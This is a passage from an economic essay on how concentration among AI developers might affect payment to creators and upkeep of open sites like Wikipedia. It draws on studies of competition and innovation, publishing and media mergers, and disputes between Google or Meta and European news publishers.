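An intermediary may also keep much of the money. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) likens data-selling companies such as Scale AI to a union of creators, because both sell many people's work as a single seller. But such a company has no duty to pass on the proceeds. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 data deals and found that only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors. It warns that people with no financial stake in the data have no financial reason to maintain its quality.

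Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain through organisations of their own. They argue that competition drives the price of information towards zero because copying costs almost nothing, so its producers need some market power to earn a return. Besides payment, such organisations could bargain over credit, how developers use the work and what they report about it.

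Holding the group together would be difficult. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study creators who choose whether to share their work with a platform's AI in return for some of its revenue. They find a connection to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A developer could exploit this by offering a good price to the first creators who leave the group. Compulsory membership would solve the problem, but it would also bind people who want developers to use their work freely. Gans cites the economist Stanley Besen's view that collecting societies for AI would need government regulation to get started.

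Competition law is another obstacle because it normally bars sellers from agreeing on prices. Dai and colleagues expect that an intermediary would need a statutory exemption, as some music licensing schemes have. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a safe harbour, a written assurance that sellers will not be prosecuted for bargaining jointly. They concede that organised sellers could become a cartel and overcharge small developers as well as large ones. A high fixed fee would be especially hard on a newcomer with few customers, and might leave the AI market more concentrated.

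One limit on how much an organised seller could charge is that it cannot easily promise not to sell the same data to later customers. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp's *Data sales and data dilution* explains that, for this reason, even the only seller of some data may lack monopoly power. A developer that expects its rivals to get the same archive next month has little reason to pay a high price today.

Another limit is that developers can hire experts to produce substitutes. In an example from *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, experts could replace a publisher's whole archive for 32% of the value of its audience. If the publisher refused to share, the developer would hire them and take every reader. The publisher does best by sharing 68% of the archive, even though at the assumed price it has to pay the developer to take it. Hiring experts to replace the rest is then no longer worthwhile,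 and the publisher keeps 32% of its readers. Collective bargaining should therefore work best for content that experts can't easily recreate, such as original reporting.

Collective bargaining could also shrink the commons it is meant to protect. Vincent and colleagues advise producers to block any way for developers to train on their work without an agreement, which would also tend to shut out researchers, archives and ordinary readers. As a possible compromise, they suggest a shared licence that keeps content open to everyone except the market leaders. This would place the burden on the developers with the most to gain from upkeep and spare small ones. Wikipedia could not simply adopt such a licence, though, because its text is already under a free one.

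## Statistical and laboratory studies of competition and investment

The models so far reach different conclusions about whether having few AI developers would support contributors better. Much depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AI, such as how strongly a firm reacts when its rivals share the benefit of its spending. Economists have measured such reactions in other industries. Most of their studies count patents or track product quality, so they show what firms invest in their own technology but provide little evidence about what firms pay outsiders. The closest evidence concerns companies that published scientific research their rivals could use.

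### Profit margins and patents across industries

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors often cited, and measured competition by profit margins, with thinner margins indicating more competition. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. It peaked where margins, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, which was also the typical industry's margin. Compared with that peak, the estimates imply about 36% fewer patents at a margin of 10% and about 44% fewer at zero margin.

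Innovation can also change competition, since a firm with a successful invention can charge more. To separate this effect from the effect of competition on innovation, the researchers used policy changes that affected industries in different years, such as the privatisation of British steel in 1987, the European single market, and the remedies that Britain's competition authority imposed on brewers. The curve hardly changed, and it kept its shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents. The estimates based on research spending were too imprecise to rule out chance, though, partly because few British firms reported it before 1990.

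Aghion, Bloom and colleagues explain the curve with a model of two firms that improve their technology one step at a time. Firms that are level earn little when competition is strong, so they invest more to get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind can at best draw level, and competition reduces the profit from doing so, so it invests less. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. Each step halves production costs, and a firm that is behind sometimes catches up by copying, without spending anything, at a rate of 0.3 per period.

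| | Level firms collude fully | Level firms collude partly | No collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of a level firm, as a share of a leader's | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Innovation rate of each level firm | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Innovation rate of a firm that is behind | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Share of the time that one firm is ahead | 58% | 67% | 73% |
| Total innovation (full collusion = 100) | 100 | 102 | 101 |

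As competition increases, level firms become unequal sooner, so the industry spends more of its time with one firm discouraged. Beyond some point, this outweighs the extra effort of the level firms. The rise and fall are tiny with these numbers, and with other numbers the curve only rises or only falls.

Later studies found different relationships. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, examined listed American manufacturers and used exchange rates as the source of variation in competition, because a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper and squeezes domestic margins. More competition went with slightly fewer patents. Hashmi attributes the difference from the British results to the fact that British firms were closer to each other technologically, so more of them had a close rival to get ahead of, but adds that differences in the data may also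 be responsible. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, also studied American manufacturing, over more than two decades, but found that competitive industries had more patents and faster productivity growth, however they measured market power. Peneder and Wörter (2013), in *Competition, R&D and Innovation*, did find an inverted U among Swiss firms, measuring competition by the number of competitors. Firms with few competitors did more research when they gained another, while firms with many did less.

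The two studies of American manufacturing disagree even about the direction of the effect, so they are weak evidence about AI. The British result is also hard to apply, because margins and market shares measure different things. If a market's only two firms are in a price war, their thin margins make it count as highly competitive, but its Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is calculated from market shares, is at least 5,000. The chatbot market is concentrated by market share, but that alone doesn't show which side of the peak it is on.

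The explanation for the curve may apply to AI better than the curve itself does. The leading AI developers are close in quality, so the explanation suggests that more competition would make them invest more in getting ahead. That would give them a reason to pay for exclusive data but not to support Wikipedia, since better open sites improve every developer's models.

### Computer chips and hard disks

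Studies of a single industry can model its history in more detail, which matters when the industry, like AI, has only a few firms. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, fitted a model to the market for personal computer processors, where Intel's only serious rival was AMD. In a simulation without AMD, processors improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices left customers $12 billion a year worse off. In another simulation, Intel shut AMD out of half the market, and customers were better off because the small yearly improvements compounded.

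A monopolist innovates faster in this model partly because processors last for years. Owners will buy again only if the new processor is clearly better, so Intel competes with its own old products. AI developers mostly rent out access by the month or by the unit of use, so a monopolist would go on collecting that income from a model it had stopped improving. Goettler also reports that competition raises innovation when the market is growing fast, or when customers care a great deal about quality and little about price. The AI market is growing fast, so the Intel result could easily reverse there. The monopoly result is also simulated, since AMD was in the market throughout.

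In hard disks, about a dozen manufacturers merged into three over 20 years. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled how these firms invested, merged and left the industry. They found that innovation rises with the first few competitors and then levels off, so that another competitor adds little. They conclude that the usual practice of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain is about right. A 2016 draft of the same study, with data ending only a year earlier, had put the cut-off at five firms, so the exact number depends heavily on modelling choices. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota list the general difficulties as a small sample, a changing environment and models that allow more than one outcome.

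OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take most of what businesses spend on APIs, so either cut-off would rule out a merger between two of them. But the reasoning behind the cut-offs is about better disks at lower prices. Disk makers buy their components and do not draw on a shared resource that shrinks as they sell more. The plateau in their innovation therefore does not indicate how the upkeep of the commons varies with the number of AI developers.

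### Published research that rivals can use

Company scientists often publish their results, and a competitor can then build a product on them. A developer that funds an open site is in a similar position. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) searches patents for references to about 800,000 papers by employees of American listed manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. A reference in the company's own patents shows that it used its research, and a reference in a competitor's patents shows a spillover. The paper gives a spillover more weight the more the two companies' sales overlap.

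Patent citations are an imperfect sign of research use, so the researchers checked them against a 1994 survey of laboratory directors. Companies whose patents cited other companies' papers more often also rated other companies' research as more important to their projects.

Arora and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time. A company published about 0.7% fewer papers two years after rivals' references to its papers rose by 10%, and about 0.7% more after its own references rose by 10%. But a promising new field attracts both a company and its rivals, which would hide some of the harm from rivals' use. The researchers therefore used changes in state and federal tax credits for research, which gave rivals a reason to invent more whether or not the field was promising. The estimated fall in papers for a 10% rise in rivals' references then roughly doubled, to 1.4%.

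For the average company, which published about 19 papers a year, one more reference to its research by a rival reduced its output by about 0.21 papers, while one more by the company itself increased it by about 0.33, so roughly two of its own references offset three by rivals. Stock market investors also valued a company's published research more when the company used it in its own inventions, and less when close competitors did.

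Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal. A rival with a generous tax credit becomes a stronger competitor in other ways too, which may be why the company cut its research. The tax credits also do not correct the estimate for a company's own use, which is probably too high. Because the study counts papers, some of the decline could come from companies doing the same research but publishing less of it.

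The trend over the period fits the pattern. Papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60%, while patents per dollar showed no clear trend, so companies seem to have moved from research towards product development. In 1990 patents were as likely to refer to a company's own research as to a rival's, but by 2015 references to rivals' research were twice as likely, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues calculate that these shifts could account for up to 40% of the fall in papers, by multiplying the estimated percentage responses by the growth in references (about 350% for rivals and 150% for own use). This method overstates the effect of such large changes. Compounding the responses instead gives a fall in papers of about 13%, a little over a fifth of the decline.

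The response to free-riding that Arora and colleagues measured is much weaker than the theory of upkeep spending suggests. In the earlier example, replacing a monopolist with two equal firms cut spending on open sites by three-quarters. But companies that publish research have some protection from free-riding, because they know the results first and employ the people who understand them best. A developer that pays for a better encyclopaedia has neither advantage, so it would probably respond more strongly than those companies did.

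Some spillovers do a company no harm because they go to companies it doesn't compete with. Companies with cited papers received an average of 8.6 references a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting for how closely the companies competed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer loses nothing when students and journalists use a site it has paid for, and only use by other AI developers gives it a reason to hesitate over paying.

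The study measures how rivals use research but not how many rivals there are, so applying its results to concentration requires an inference. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, comes closer to testing the effect of concentration, using data on American firms in the 1920s and 1930s. Firms were more likely to invest in science if they were large and operated in concentrated industries, where they could keep more of the benefit. This is the most direct statistical support for the idea that concentration helps. Firms also invested partly to make up for American universities, which lagged behind the scientific frontier, especially in the fields those firms depended on. Large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, and this paper cannot isolate the effect of concentration.

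The decline since the 1980s also fits poorly with a simple case for concentration. Arora and colleagues note other research finding that many American markets became more concentrated over the same period, yet rivals made more use of published research and companies produced less of it. They suggest that leading firms may now hold their position for a shorter time, or that knowledge travels faster. Both explanations apply to AI. The researchers also point out that research declined least in the life sciences, where patents are strongest, which suggests that the ability to exclude rivals may matter more than the number of rivals.

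### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

Bell Labs is the best-known case of a monopolist funding basic science. It belonged to AT&T, whose Bell System controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones in 1956. When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains that AT&T funded a wide range of them because it expected some part of so large a company to find a use for the results. By 1950 Bell Labs employed about 1% of all American scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser.

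A firm with the whole market and many lines of work can expect to use more of what it discovers, as the theory of appropriability predicts. But regulators also set AT&T's charges to give it a fair return on its investment, so telephone customers paid for much of the research and AT&T had little to lose from sharing it. An unregulated AI monopolist would have to pay for open sites out of its own profits. One example also can't show what a typical monopolist would do.

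AT&T patented many of its inventions and did not always let others use them. The American government sued it in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment, alleging among other things that it refused to license its patents to competitors. The settlement in 1956 left the monopoly intact but required AT&T to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. It also barred the company from entering other industries.

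Watzinger and colleagues compared later patents that built on these inventions with patents that built on similar inventions by other owners. In the first five years, follow-on inventions by other companies rose by 17%. They rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and by about 6% among large, old companies. The gain was entirely outside telecommunications. Competitors in telephone equipment now had the technology, but AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factory and refused to connect other makers' telephones.

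AT&T did somewhat less work on the freed inventions, though the loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere. The AT&T case is weak evidence about what a similar rule would do in AI. In theory, forcing a leader to share can discourage it from investing, because rivals replace it sooner. AT&T faced no such threat in the fields that gained, since it sold nothing in them. If a government made the leading AI developer share its licensed archives with direct competitors, the developer might well stop buying archives.

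The US government broke up the Bell System in 1984, separating the local telephone companies from the equipment factory, the long-distance business and Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% (plausible range 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 patents a year. Bell's successor companies took out about 24% fewer patents than a weighted mix of comparable firms, but no fewer important ones. Patents also became more varied, covering about 9% more of the patent office's narrow categories. In a similar comparison, oil-related patents rose by about 15% after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil.

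These results favour competition, and they come from real changes in market structure rather than simulations. But they measure patents, which give the inventor a right to exclude others, so they are better evidence about exclusive data than about open sites. On the day the breakup took effect, the *New York Times* worried that Bell Labs would turn from long-term research to short-term product development. Patent counts can't fully settle whether this happened, because basic research often ends in a paper that anyone may use. Arora and colleagues include AT&T's separation from Bell Labs in 1996 among their examples of American companies withdrawing from science, alongside DuPont's closure of its central laboratory in 2016.

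The breakup also separated a company that controlled the route to customers from the businesses that used this route, which is different from dividing up a group of similar competitors. Once independent, the local telephone companies turned to other suppliers, and the share of equipment they bought from AT&T's factory fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Google's control of search alongside its AI products is a closer parallel than the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. By analogy, a search engine with no AI answers of its own to promote might send more readers to publishers. Splitting one AI developer into two would not have this effect.

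### Markets in the laboratory

Experimenters can change the number of firms or the strength of competition while holding everything else fixed, which no study of real industries can do. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014), participants played firms that paid for a chance to move one technological step ahead. The researchers varied competition by changing how much two firms earned when they were level. Stronger competition led level firms to invest more and firms that had fallen behind to invest less, as the inverted-U model predicts. The experiment does not show how often AI developers are level, and its participants kept the advances they paid for, whereas upkeep of a commons also benefits rivals.

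Laboratory markets for a shared resource bear more directly on depletion. Mason and Phillips studied markets of two to five firms in which each firm's costs rose with the output of the whole industry. Cooperation among such firms protects the resource but raises prices, so the best number of firms is higher when they cooperate.

The earlier model of AI answers shows how much this could matter. In that model, the best number of developers was four if each cared only about its own profit. If each instead gives every rival's profit a tenth of the weight it gives its own, they all sell fewer answers, and the best number rises to six. If the weight is more than a quarter, even a very large number of developers sells too few answers.

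Experiments also show that cooperation is harder to maintain in larger groups. In 1963 Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had participants set prices in markets of two or three sellers. Standard theory predicts the same price in both, but prices were higher with two. Later experimenters found the same when the sellers' products differed. In some studies of cooperation, however, the effect of adding people wears off quickly. If developers give less weight to each other's profits as their number grows, the best number of developers in the example is between four and six.

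Upkeep, however, is easier with fewer developers. Two or three that meet repeatedly are more likely than ten to sustain a joint fund for open sites, since each can see whether the others have paid and can stop paying if they have not. The participants in these experiments played sellers and faced no writers or photographers who could stop contributing, so the results do not show whether firms that cooperate would spend anything on the people who supply their training data.

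## What mergers among media companies did to creators

Publishers, broadcasters and newspapers buy or commission creative work, so their mergers give more direct evidence than laboratory markets can of what happens to creators when there are fewer buyers. Most of the evidence suggests that creators' pay falls. The evidence on variety is more favourable to concentration, though much of it is disputed.

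### Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster

In November 2020 Penguin Random House, the largest book publisher in the United States, agreed to buy Simon & Schuster, the third largest, for $2.175 billion. The Justice Department sued a year later. It argued that the merged company would have enough buyer power to pay some authors less, not that readers would pay more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed and blocked the purchase in *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022).

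The case concerned advances, which publishers pay authors up front against future royalties and authors keep even if the royalties never catch up. The government limited its case to "anticipated top-selling books", those with advances of at least $250,000. More than 85% of these books never earn back their advance, so the advance is usually all the author receives from the publisher. These books make up 2% of the titles publishers buy but 70% of their spending on advances, about $1 billion a year. The five largest publishers had 91% of this market, compared with 55% of the market for books with lower advances.

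The merged company would have had 49% of the top market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index would have risen by 891 points to 3,111.

The government's economist, Nicholas Hill, treated each sale as an auction in which the winner pays just enough to beat the second-highest bidder. If three publishers would pay up to $900,000, $800,000 and $600,000 for a book, the author gets about $800,000. If the two highest bidders merge, the author gets about $600,000, because the merged company only has to beat the third. If any other two merge, the price stays the same.

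Hill calculated that Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster would be the top two bidders for about 12% of the books. On average, the merger would reduce advances by about 4% ($44,000) for Penguin Random House's authors and 11.5% ($105,000) for Simon & Schuster's. Simon & Schuster's authors would lose more because Penguin Random House is so often the next-best bidder for their books. The figures in the judgment imply market shares of about 37% and 12%, which would put the total loss at roughly $30 million a year, or 3% of spending on these advances. Hill also ran models that the publishers' own economists had used before the lawsuit. These predicted declines of 3.7% to 7.4% for Penguin Random House's authors and 6.4% to 19.2% for Simon & Schuster's.

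The publishers replied that the harm would be too rare to be substantial. Their economist found, in records from 18 literary agencies, that the two companies were the top two bidders only 6% to 7% of the time. They pointed out that most of these books sell through one-to-one negotiation instead of auctions. Rivals said they would keep bidding as before, and the publishers argued that agents could always find another bidder. Penguin Random House also promised that its imprints, or separately named editorial groups, would bid against Simon & Schuster's even when no outside publisher was bidding.

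Judge Florence Pan accepted that Hill's model was only a rough approximation but found it consistent with the other evidence. Losing a possible bidder weakens the author even without an auction, because a publisher in a one-to-one negotiation offers a good price knowing that the agent can go elsewhere. The judge called the promise about imprints unenforceable and contrary to the company's interest. Internal emails showed that Penguin Random House's imprints often coordinated their bids. In one auction they made the three highest bids, all $600,000, and an executive was glad afterwards that they had not gone higher. No new publisher had become a strong competitor to the big five in thirty years.

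The court also found that the big publishers competed hard on advances but hardly at all on other terms. They had all cut e-book royalties from 50% to 25%, spread advances over four instalments instead of two, and refused to buy books without the audio rights. Agents had resisted these changes without success. The judge took the uniformity as evidence of tacit coordination. If AI developers behaved similarly, they might bid up the price of an archive without offering its writers better credit or more control over how developers used their work.

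Because the court stopped the merger, nobody knows how far advances would have fallen. The ruling covers only the best-paid authors, since most others can also sell to smaller publishers. But the publishers did not dispute that a significant fall in advances would leave some authors unable to write and result in fewer books. Both sides therefore accepted that buyer power can reduce the supply of new work as well as its price.

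### Measuring what creators lost

The publishers cited an earlier merger, between Penguin and Random House in 2013, as evidence that consolidation does no harm. Advances for expected top sellers had been falling before that merger and kept falling afterward, while the market for mass-market paperbacks shrank. The government replied that these advances fell further than advances for other books. The court found the evidence inconclusive.

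Shi (2024), in *Mergers and Mismatches in the Labor Market for Creativity*, studied the same merger with data from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Shi used the pairings of authors and publishers from before the merger to estimate how much value each possible pairing would create, then simulated the market with the two companies combined. This value includes money and anything else the author and publisher care about, such as an editor who understands the book.

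In the simulation, publishers gained at authors' expense. Every group of authors who stayed with the merged company lost, and bestselling authors lost most, which supports the government's focus on them in the later case. New and moderately successful authors whom the company drew from other publishers did better. A study of readers alone would not have shown the harm, because the number of ratings and the average rating barely changed.

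The merger's effect on total value depended on how the companies combined. Total value rose if each book could draw on the strengths of whichever old company suited it better. It fell if the merged company blended the two companies' strengths or kept only Random House's, because fewer authors then had a publisher that suited them.

Shi had no data on advances, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the authors' loss was money and how much was a worse fit with their editors. Xue and He's *Monopolizing Minds* measures pay, though for inventors instead of writers, using Census Bureau records that follow individual inventors in the United States over time. After mergers, inventors whose labour market became more concentrated earned less and produced fewer patents at both the buying and the bought companies, especially where the market was already concentrated. The comparison with authors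 is imperfect because inventors are employees and most authors are not. The fall in patents also need not come entirely from lower pay, since a merged company might drop duplicate research. Still, the study measured actual earnings, and they fell, as the court predicted authors' earnings would.

A merged buyer could pay more if the merger made it more efficient. The Becker Friedman Institute summarises theoretical work in which a merger of two employers in one market lowers wages at both unless it makes them more efficient. The publishers in the 2022 case tried to show that they would make such savings, but the judge excluded their evidence because they had not verified it.

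### Radio after 1996

American rules once limited a company to three or four radio stations in a local market. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the limit to between five and eight, with the highest limits in the largest markets, and set off a wave of mergers. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997 and measured variety by the number of programming formats, such as country, classical and top 40.

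| Stations in the market | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| All markets | −3.7 | +3.2 | +3.4 |

The radio markets that lost the most owners gained the most formats and the fewest stations. But formats also multiplied where ownership hardly changed, so most of the growth had other causes. Berry and Waldfogel used the new ownership limits to isolate the effect of concentration. Their main estimates imply that each owner lost led to about 0.15 more formats and 0.3 fewer stations. For the average market, that means about half an extra format, out of a total gain of 3.4, and about one station fewer than it would otherwise have had.

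Berry and Waldfogel explain the result by placing all possible programming on a line from 0 to 1, with listeners' tastes spread evenly along it. People listen less the further the nearest station is from their taste. Two separately owned stations both settle at the midpoint, because either would lose listeners by moving away. In one example, each earns 0.075 there. A single owner of both would move them to one quarter and three quarters, where they no longer take each other's audience. More people then find something close to their taste, and each station earns about 0.14.

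A single owner can also stop its stations competing by closing one, as in an example where a merger turns three separate stations into two and leaves listeners with less choice. Owners also have a reason not to make their stations too different, since a gap between them would attract a new competitor. The data fit this last possibility. Two stations with the same owner in the same market were less likely than unrelated stations to have identical formats (5.0% of pairs against 5.8%) but much more likely to have similar ones (27.7% against 17.6%). Similar formats can share many songs. Of the 30 songs that rock stations played most in one week of 1998, 14 were also in the top 30 for alternative rock.

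The finding that concentration raised total variety depends on the method used. Other methods also showed fewer stations and more formats per station, but the effect on the total number of formats was often close to zero, and one method reversed it. *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (Sweeting, 2010) found that companies that bought competing music stations made them less alike and gained listeners by doing so. But these stations became more like those of other owners, so variety across the market did not increase.

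Neither study covers what presenters or musicians earned. If mergers left the average market with one fewer station than it would otherwise have had, there were probably fewer jobs for presenters, even though listeners had as many formats to choose from.

### Newspapers

A newspaper's quality depends heavily on how many journalists it employs, so newspaper mergers connect variety and creators' work more closely than radio mergers do. In *Ownership Consolidation and Product Characteristics*, Fan (2013) built a model of American daily newspapers and simulated a merger in Minneapolis. Owners in the model choose the price of their papers. According to Fan's 2010 working paper, *Ownership Consolidation and Product Quality*, they also choose the space for news and the numbers of reporters and opinion staff. Fan found that forecasts of a merger's effects can be badly wrong if they leave out changes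 in content.

A merged owner might employ fewer reporters because some of the readers it loses at one paper switch to another it owns. In a hypothetical example, cutting ten reporters saves a newspaper $1 million but loses it readers worth $1.2 million, a third of whom switch to the other paper in town. An independent owner would keep the reporters, but an owner of both papers would lose only $800,000 worth of readers and would make the cut. An early draft by Fan put the median loss to readers at $16 per household from mergers in markets with two newspaper owners and $5 in markets with three, which suggests that losing the last competitor does the most harm.

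George's *What's Fit To Print* (2001) used newspapers' own lists of reporters' assignments to measure which topics they covered, and found that variety increased as ownership became more concentrated. As in the radio example, one owner gains little by sending two reporters to the same council meeting, so it can assign one of them to another topic. For political outlook, however, competition appears to increase variety. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2012) studied American newspapers in the early twentieth century, when papers used their politics to set themselves apart from rivals, so an owner without rivals had less need of a second political viewpoint. In the paper's model, competition increased ideological diversity, though the market still supplied too little of it.

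### How far this applies to AI developers

A single owner of several radio stations or newspapers may widen variety because it does not want its own products to compete for the same audience. An AI developer usually sells general-purpose models that answer questions on every subject, so it lacks this reason to seek variety. It would still avoid paying twice for the same news, but in the model by Dai and colleagues, a single buyer of training data underinvests most in original work, which would make the data narrower. The radio result therefore gives little reason to expect a dominant AI developer to buy more varied material.

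The evidence on pay applies better to AI training data, but only to content that its owner can withhold. A publisher cannot legally print a new book without buying the rights, so a merger between publishers removes a bidder that would have had to pay. Where AI developers have taken text from the open web without paying, there was no bidding for a merger to weaken.

A merger of AI developers would work differently from a merger of publishers, because several developers can license the same archive. If three developers each pay a newspaper $10 million and two of them merge, the newspaper could lose a third of its licensing income, a much larger fall than Hill predicted for authors. The merged developer might agree to pay more because it has more users, but if it refused, the newspaper would have one fewer alternative.

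Publishers also need their authors to find readers. Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster spent an average of $40,000 to $90,000 marketing each book with an advance above $250,000. An AI developer has no similar reason to build a writer's audience, and its product may draw some of those readers away.

Buyer power in publishing has lasted for decades because no new company has joined the top five, whereas the leading AI developers have changed places within months. A developer that underpaid for an archive could soon face a new rival willing to bid more. None of these mergers involved unpaid contributors, so they don't show how concentration among AI developers would affect Wikipedia's editors.

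## How earlier platforms treated publishers, creators and shared software

Search engines and social networks obtained most of their material without buying it, as AI developers later did, and several of them became dominant. They have dealt with the people they relied on for about twenty years, much longer than the market for AI licences has existed. The main difference from AI developers is that these platforms usually sent readers to the sites they used or gave creators an audience, whereas an AI answer often replaces the visit.

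### Google and the German and Spanish press

In August 2013 Germany gave press publishers the right to stop search engines from showing more than a few words of their articles. About 200 publishers, including Axel Springer, the owner of the newspaper *Bild*, demanded fees through the collecting society VG Media. Google, which had more than 90% of German search, instead asked them to let it show excerpts for free. In October 2014 it began showing only headlines for publishers that refused.

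Axel Springer gave in after two weeks and granted Google a free licence. Firstpost reported in *Germany's top news publisher Axel Springer bows to Google* (2014) that visits from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and from Google News by 80%. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said the company would otherwise have "shot [itself] out of the market". The other members of VG Media also granted Google a free licence.

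Axel Springer's overall loss was smaller than those figures suggest. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2020) estimate that total visits to its outlets fell by 8%, and find no significant loss across all the outlets that held out. Their 2016 draft of the article put the fall in Axel Springer's visits from search at only 10%. The company's figures covered just the four brands it had withheld, which may explain much of the gap, but it was also asking regulators to curb Google and had an interest in reporting a large loss.

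The theory of buyer power predicts that a publisher will get a better price when it faces several buyers than when it faces only one. In Germany, neither Google nor the smaller buyers paid. The portals T-Online, web.de and GMX dropped articles from *Bild* and other VG Media newspapers completely, according to AFP's *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014). A listing was worth more to the publisher, for the readers it brought, than to the portal. Because only Google received a free licence, the law strengthened the dominant firm's position against its small competitors.

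Google's size did limit what it could do. Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt (2015), declined to act against the shortened listings, because the law was unclear and Google risked having to pay damages. But it warned that removing publishers from the results entirely could break competition law. The small portals did not face this limit. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could not enforce its law on publishers' rights, because the government had failed to notify the European Commission of it.

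A Spanish law that took effect in January 2015 required news aggregators (sites that list other outlets' stories) to pay a fee that publishers could not waive. The rule was meant to stop publishers from undercutting each other. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News two weeks before the law took effect, arguing that it could not pay because the service carried no advertising. The campaign site leistungsschutzrecht.info (2014) reported that the publishers' association that had lobbied for the fee then asked the Spanish and European authorities to intervene.

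Calzada and Gil compared Spanish outlets with French ones and found that the closure of Google News in Spain cut daily visits by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at smaller outlets. They also found signs of lower advertising income. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used the browsing records of more than 100,000 Spaniards to match each Google News user with a non-user who read the same amount and kind of news after the closure. They attributed any earlier difference between the two to Google News. Before the closure, its users had read about 20% more news in total, counting Google's own page, and had viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites.

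Small publishers bore almost all of the loss. Large ones received about as many page views as before, because people who stopped arriving at individual articles went to the front page instead. The large publishers that wanted the fee therefore risked little by demanding it. Readers also saw less breaking news and fewer stories that their usual outlets did not cover. The sample included only desktop users of Microsoft software, but the estimate for publishers falls within Calzada and Gil's range.

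Google News returned to Spain in 2022, after a new law let publishers negotiate individually. Google's AI Overviews have changed such negotiations, because people who see them click through to outside sites much less often. A publisher now has less to lose by withholding its articles from Google's AI answers, if it can do so without also disappearing from search.

### French fines and the ruling against Meta

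A French law of July 2019 implemented an EU directive that gave press publishers the right to authorise or refuse online reuse of their work. Google again offered to show extracts only for publishers who asked for no payment. In April 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate in good faith.

Google did not comply, and in July 2021 the authority fined it €500 million (*Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, 2021). Google had refused to discuss payment for existing uses separately from a new partnership that mainly concerned other services. Google accepted binding commitments in 2022, and in March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking some of them. This was the fourth decision in four years, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2024). One breach concerned Bard,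 Google's chatbot at the time. Publishers could not keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how Google displayed them elsewhere.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, signed an agreement with a newspaper association in December 2021 and another with a collecting society in June 2024. Both had expired by the end of January 2025, and French newspapers have received nothing from Meta for their rights since then, though their articles still appear on its services. Meta insisted on its own method of calculating payments and offered money only for articles that users post on Facebook. It also gave the publishers too little information to judge the offers.

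On 8 July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith for the period since the start of 2025 and to hand over the necessary information within 15 days. The orders, described in the authority's *Related rights* (2026), also forbid Meta to change how it displays the publishers' content during the talks, which rules out the tactic Google used in Germany. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals on 29 October, and Meta said it would comply, as Reuters reported in *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026).

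These measures are temporary. The authority has found only that Meta is likely to have abused a dominant position in social networking, and it has not set a price. A legal right to payment can be worth very little if the buyer controls the price. In Germany, Corint Media, the successor to VG Media, asked Google for €420 million a year under the EU directive, and in 2023 it accepted an interim payment of €3.2 million a year.

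French visual artists have had a similar experience to the newspapers. Their collecting society, ADAGP (2026), agreed terms with Meta in October 2024 for works people share on Meta's platforms, but the agreement has expired and the two sides could not agree on a renewal. In August a French press association asked the authority to impose orders on Google over its AI answers, similar to those it had imposed on Meta.

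### Australia and Canada

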